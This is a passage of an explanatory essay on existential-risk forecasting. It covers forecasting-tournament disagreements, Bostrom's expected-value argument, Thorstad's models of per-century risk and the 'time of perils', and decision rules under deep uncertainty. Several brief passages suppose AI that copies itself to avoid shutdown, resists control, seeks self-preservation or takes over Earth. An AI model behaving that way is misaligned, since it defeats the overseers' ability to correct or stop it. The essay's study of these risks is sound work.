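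The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent testing group would find an AI capable of copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected learning the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants' estimates from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Most of their disagreement evidently did not concern anything they expected to see by 2030.

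Some of the disagreement concerned time and severity. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years, and included a halving of the population or very low well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics gave 30 per cent and the concerned group 40 per cent. Because the question both extended the period and added outcomes, the answers don't show which change mattered more.

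The remaining disagreement looked more like a difference in outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Similarly, people in the tournament who gave high estimates for AI had tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics too, which evidence about AI alone would not explain.

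Field also found two outlooks among AI experts, in a survey of 111 people that measured agreement with statements and did not ask for probabilities. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can switch off, and others as an agent that may resist control. Those who knew about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation, and people who are already worried may be more likely to read about safety. Giving respondents a short article to read barely changed their views. Only about a tenth of the people Field e-mailed replied.

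Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation of why so few participants changed their forecasts during the tournament. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when no result could soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried others were. The difference between their long-term and short-term forecasts could have another cause, since someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it far surpasses humans should expect little to look unusual before then, but their overestimate of others' worry is harder to explain without bias.

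Rosenberg and colleagues also found that, for both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Deferring to well-informed peers is often sensible, but if many forecasters do it, a hundred similar estimates may contain far fewer independent judgements.

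## What probability estimates can support in decisions

Forecasters whose estimates of existential risk differ a hundredfold could still agree on what to do if even the lowest estimate justified a large effort. Bostrom's calculation suggests that it would. On his lowest estimate of the number of future lives, 10¹⁶, cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point saves a hundred million lives in expectation. He also gives a figure of 10⁵² lives for a future of digital minds. Even if that figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would save 10³⁰ lives in expectation.

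The calculation needs several premises besides a probability:

- Lives usually have significant positive value, and two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
- A life counts equally whenever someone lives it, and whether or not that person exists yet.
- People should maximize expected value, even if their action has only a one in a hundred million chance of making a difference.
- If humanity avoids the catastrophe, a billion people at a time really will live for a billion years.

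Bostrom presents the assumptions about the value of lives as a simplification, and people with person-affecting views reject them. The assumption about survival is easier to miss because it concerns what happens after the catastrophe is avoided.

### A model with risk in every century

The philosopher David Thorstad grants the premises about value and challenges the one about survival. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Let V be the expected value of the future. Humanity has a 1 − r chance of getting through this century, which would add v and leave it facing the same prospects again:

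V = (1 − r) × (v + V)  
V = v(1 − r)/r, and therefore v + V = v/r

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f but can't change the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r, and surviving it is worth v/r, so:

gain = f × r × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out. Halving the risk is worth the same to someone who thinks it is 20 per cent as to someone who thinks it is 1 per cent:

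| | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the future | 4v | 99v |
| Value of surviving this century | 5v | 100v |
| Extra chance of survival from halving this century's risk | 10 points | 0.5 points |
| Gain | 0.5v | 0.5v |

The pessimist sees more risk to remove, but she also expects humanity to die out sooner afterwards. If both people can remove one percentage point of risk instead of half of it, the work is worth more to the optimist (v) than to the pessimist (0.05v), although most people would expect the opposite.

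The gain can still be large, since v is the value of a whole century of human life. Removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth a tenth of that. Thorstad accepts that such work may be valuable, and even that its benefits to people alive today might be enough to justify some of it. He denies only that its value is astronomical. In Bostrom's example a century contains a billion lives, so removing a millionth of a percentage point from this century's risk saves:

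10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ ÷ 0.2 = 50 lives, if the risk is 20 per cent in every century  
10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ ÷ 0.01 = 1,000 lives, if it is 1 per cent

Bostrom's answer was a hundred million.

Later centuries might be better or more populous than this one, but that would strengthen the optimist's case for reducing risk far more than the pessimist's. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk gains 4.5v when the risk is 20 per cent and about 50,000v when it is 0.2 per cent. A lasting cut also does little for the pessimist's case, since reducing the risk by 10 per cent in every future century gains only 0.56v if the risk starts at 20 per cent.

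### Mistakes in the moral mathematics

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that published calculations mix up cumulative risk with risk per period, and leave out background risk and changes in population.

Cumulative risk is the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time in the future. Bostrom's figure is correct for a cut of a millionth of a percentage point in cumulative risk, but such a cut is much harder than it sounds. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting ten million centuries, the risk per century can be no more than about 1.8 in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than 20 per cent. People alive now have little control over most of those centuries. If later centuries were almost free of risk, however, cutting this century's risk would reduce cumulative risk by nearly as much, and Bostrom's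 figure would still be correct.

Background risk is the danger from everything other than the hazard under study. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending 250 billion dollars to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. They assumed that humanity would otherwise keep a population of 10 billion for a million years. Thorstad recalculated the cost of saving one year of life, and for one of their three models the results are:

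| Assumption | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | $18 to $50 |
| Total existential risk is 20% per century | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| Total risk is 20%, and the spending reduces biological risk only this century | $35,000 to $100,000 |

By comparison, Thorstad puts the cost of the best global health programmes at about $100 per year of life. Many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so the spending might still pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but it would no longer be an exceptional bargain.

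The population figures are also doubtful. Most demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then fall. Thorstad cites one projection in which, if women average 1.66 children, no more than 20 to 30 billion people remain to be born, far fewer than 10¹⁶. Groups with large families could reverse the decline, though Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too and that children don't reliably adopt their parents' views about family size. A projection over many centuries is weak evidence for any particular total, but it is a good reason not to assume that Earth's population will stay high.

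Even if humanity settles the stars, the value of preventing extinction depends on how fast the population grows. Christian Tarsney modelled settlers who spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, spending a million dollars on preventing extinction does more good than spending it on global health if later extinction risk is below about 1.3 per cent per century. Thorstad assumes instead that each colony takes a thousand years to fill up before anyone moves on to the next star, five light-years away, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15 per cent per century.

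### The time of perils

These results change if risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. This is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which takes its name from a phrase of Carl Sagan's. Suppose that the dangerous period lasts N centuries and that V_safe is the value of the future once it is over. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then gains approximately:

f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

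This is the extra chance of surviving the present century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of what follows. (The exact formula adds a small term, never more than fv.) Thorstad calculates the gain from a 10 per cent cut when the risk in each dangerous century is 20 per cent:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
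| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

If the risk stayed at 20 per cent forever, the same cut would gain 0.1v. The gain is very large only if the danger ends soon and the world afterwards is extremely safe. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend a lot on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die within the year, so it makes more sense for that person to enjoy the time left.

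If two dangerous centuries are followed by a very safe future, pessimism about the present can strengthen the case for action. The value of a 10 per cent cut in risk increases with the risk in each dangerous century, until that risk reaches about 50 per cent.

One argument for the hypothesis is that people will become wiser. Ord hopes that humanity will mature as a person does and acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds this too vague to show that risk would fall as far as the argument requires. If the largest countries acted together, for example, each would protect at most about twenty times as many people as before, so its reasons to reduce the risk would grow at most twentyfold.

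A better argument comes from economics. As people grow richer, further consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they will pay more for safety. Risk might therefore rise and then fall, as some economists think pollution does in industrialising countries (a Kuznets curve). Trammell and Aschenbrenner add in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that if a dangerous technology already exists, halting progress isn't safe, and faster progress may lower the total risk by bringing solutions sooner.

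Thorstad, responding to an earlier version by Leopold Aschenbrenner, called this one of the best arguments for the time of perils but had several doubts. That version treated consumption as the source of risk, whereas the dangers that worry pessimists most come from technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a country that can deflect asteroids away from Earth might be able to deflect them towards it. The result also assumes that society divides its resources in the best way, but every country would prefer others to pay for the world's safety. The 2025 paper concerns risky technology directly, so the objection about consumption is weaker against it. The objection about who pays remains, because the curve still depends on a planner who buys safety. Growiec and Prettner likewise warn that risk may not fall if countries fail to coordinate, or if a transformative AI's values are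 locked in before anyone recognises the danger.

Settling other planets would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for total existential risk. A hostile AI that had taken over Earth could probably reach Mars as well. Colonies many light-years apart would be harder to destroy all at once, but they probably won't exist for millennia.

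### A small chance of lasting safety

Thorstad's paper leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing every other risk. Matthew Rendall's reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, gives this possibility some weight. Rendall also distinguishes continuing risks, such as nuclear war, from risks that arise during a transition, such as the arrival of superintelligence, which people might have to survive only once. If superintelligence is impossible, it won't pose a new danger every century either.

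Rendall therefore rejects a constant rate of extinction. The Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change, assumed a rate of 0.1 per cent a year, which implies a chance of less than 1 in 22,000 of surviving for ten thousand years. Rendall thinks that chance is much too low and gives a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why he hadn't chosen 0.5 or 50 per cent, he said his estimate was a subjective judgement.

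Lasting safety and permanent dictatorship both require an institution that survives everything that has ended institutions so far. Someone who takes the possibility of a million-year dictatorship seriously should probably do the same for a million years of protection.

The probability of lasting safety matters a great deal. Suppose that there are two dangerous centuries with a 20 per cent risk in each, followed by complete safety for the rest of Bostrom's billion years. A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is then worth about 160,000v. If the alternative is a 20 per cent risk forever, the expected gain is:

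| Probability of lasting safety | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8,000v |
| 1% | 1,600v |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7v |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1v |

Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues against Thorstad that even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, so it is not enough to show that the arguments for the time of perils are inconclusive.

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, replies that nobody is entitled to 1 per cent without an argument. In the versions of the hypothesis that produce enormous values, risk is now 10 or 20 per cent, falls at least ten-thousandfold within a few centuries, and then stays low for a million years or more. A claim this detailed normally starts with a tiny probability. A critic could equally invent a future in which a dictator named Carol tortures everyone for a very long time, and ask for 1 per cent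 for that. Thorstad adds that each doubtful assumption given a small probability reduces the argument's expected value. If an argument depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 1 per cent chance of being true, its expected value falls by a factor of a million.

Chappell replied in the comments that scenarios like Carol's are far less credible than the time of perils, and that he used 1 per cent to illustrate how expected value works. He is right that an unlikely hypothesis can dominate the calculation. But the dispute is then about whether its probability is nearer 1 per cent or one in a billion, and past records and short-term forecasts are almost no help in settling that.

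### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use such estimates in their decisions, but a danger isn't negligible just because it is hard to quantify. In Bostrom's analogy, someone who can't tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion has good reason to stay out.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine rules for choosing under "deep uncertainty", when the evidence is too poor to support a single probability for each outcome. To see how such rules work, imagine a government that thinks a new technology has somewhere between a 0.1 and a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The catastrophe would cost 100 units. The government can do nothing, pay 1 unit for safeguards that halve the risk, or pay 3.5 units for a ban that eliminates it. The expected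 losses, including the cost of the policy, are:

| Policy | If the chance is 0.1% | If it is 1% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Safeguards | 1.05 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Ban | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Doing nothing is best if the chance is below 2 per cent, safeguards are best between 2 and 5 per cent, and the ban is best above 5 per cent. Different rules give different advice:

| Rule | Choice |
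|---|---|
| Pick a best guess (here 1%) and minimize expected loss | Nothing |
| Allow any policy that is best for some probability in the range | Any of the three |
| Choose the policy whose highest expected loss is lowest | Ban |
| Choose the policy that is best over the largest share of the range | Ban |
| Choose the policy that is acceptable over the largest share of the range (here, a loss of 3 or less) | Safeguards |

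The last rule, robust satisficing, comes from work at RAND on testing policies against many simulated futures. In one study, researchers compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, and a combination of the two under 1,611 sets of assumptions. The combination did better when there was at least a moderate chance both of severe climate damage and of an economy that departed from standard assumptions about learning and economies of scale. Researchers can use simulations like these to find which assumptions a choice depends on, even if nobody can say how likely those assumptions are.

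Mogensen and Thorstad defend looking for acceptable policies by comparing probabilities to voters. Suppose the government considers two nearly identical versions of the ban. Each might now be best over only about 25 per cent of the range of probabilities, so safeguards, which are best over 30 per cent, would win if each probability counted as one vote for the best policy. But splitting the ban shouldn't change the decision. If each probability instead counts as a vote for every policy it makes acceptable, similar policies don't take votes from each other.

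Deciding how large a loss is acceptable is still a problem. If the government accepted a loss of 4 instead of 3, the ban would be acceptable at every probability and would be chosen. Mogensen and Thorstad found no explanation in the RAND work of where to set such a threshold.

They also consider a more basic objection, that these rules reintroduce single probabilities. Saying that a policy is best over the "largest share" of a range requires a way to measure the range. If equal distances count equally, the ban is best over about half of it. If each tenfold increase counts equally, so that 0.1 to 1 per cent gets as much weight as 1 to 10 per cent, doing nothing is best over about 65 per cent of the range. Choosing between these measures looks like judging which probabilities are more likely to be right. If the weights express that judgement, using them to average the range gives one overall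 probability (about 5 per cent with equal distances), which the rule was supposed to avoid.

To avoid this problem, Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that perhaps no probability in the range is correct, because the evidence supports only the range as a whole. The weights would then not measure how likely each figure is to be correct. They admit that this may not persuade everyone. It also doesn't work when people apply the rule directly to possible futures instead of probabilities, since exactly one of those futures will happen.

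Even the ends of the range depend on judgement. For the time of perils, a range with a lower end of 1 per cent can lead to a different decision from one with a lower end of one in a billion, and the rules don't determine which range to use.

### Estimates made for a decision

In his summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Baum argues that quantifying a risk matters only when it affects a decision. If an action reduces a risk and has no downside, it is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. He adds that decision-makers are often more interested in the analysis behind a number than in the number.

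In the example of the new technology, a government choosing between the three policies needs to know only whether the chance of catastrophe is below 2 per cent, between 2 and 5 per cent, or above 5 per cent. It doesn't need to know whether the chance is 6 or 9 per cent, because the ban is best in either case. If the safeguards cost nothing, the government could adopt them without any estimate, but it would still need one to decide on the ban.

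Some decisions don't depend on the definition of existential catastrophe either. Suppose officials want to prevent one described event, an engineered pandemic that kills everyone before 2100. For the same price, they can screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would cut the chance of this event by 30 per cent, or stockpile protective equipment, which would cut it by 10 per cent. If the chance is p and the loss would be L, the gains are:

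screening: 0.3 × p × L  
equipment: 0.1 × p × L

Screening is three times as valuable whatever p and L are, as long as extinction would be a loss. Officials can make this choice without agreeing on how long humanity would otherwise last or whether a permanent dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe. They still need good estimates of the two percentages, and need to account for other effects, such as the equipment's usefulness in milder pandemics.

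A single figure for existential risk is much less useful for comparing different catastrophes. Suppose one project would lower the chance of extinction from 2 to 1 per cent, and another would lower the chance of a world dictatorship from 5 to 3 per cent. Someone who follows maxipok and counts both as existential catastrophes would choose the second project, because it removes twice as much risk. But if the future is otherwise worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the gains are:

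| What the dictatorship would be like | Gain from preventing extinction | Gain from preventing dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, and worth 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Permanent, but worth 60 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Permanent, and worth −100 | 1 | 4 |
| Over after a thousand years, with full recovery in a billion-year future | 1 | Almost 0 |

The probabilities are the same in every row, but the better project changes with the value and duration of the regime.
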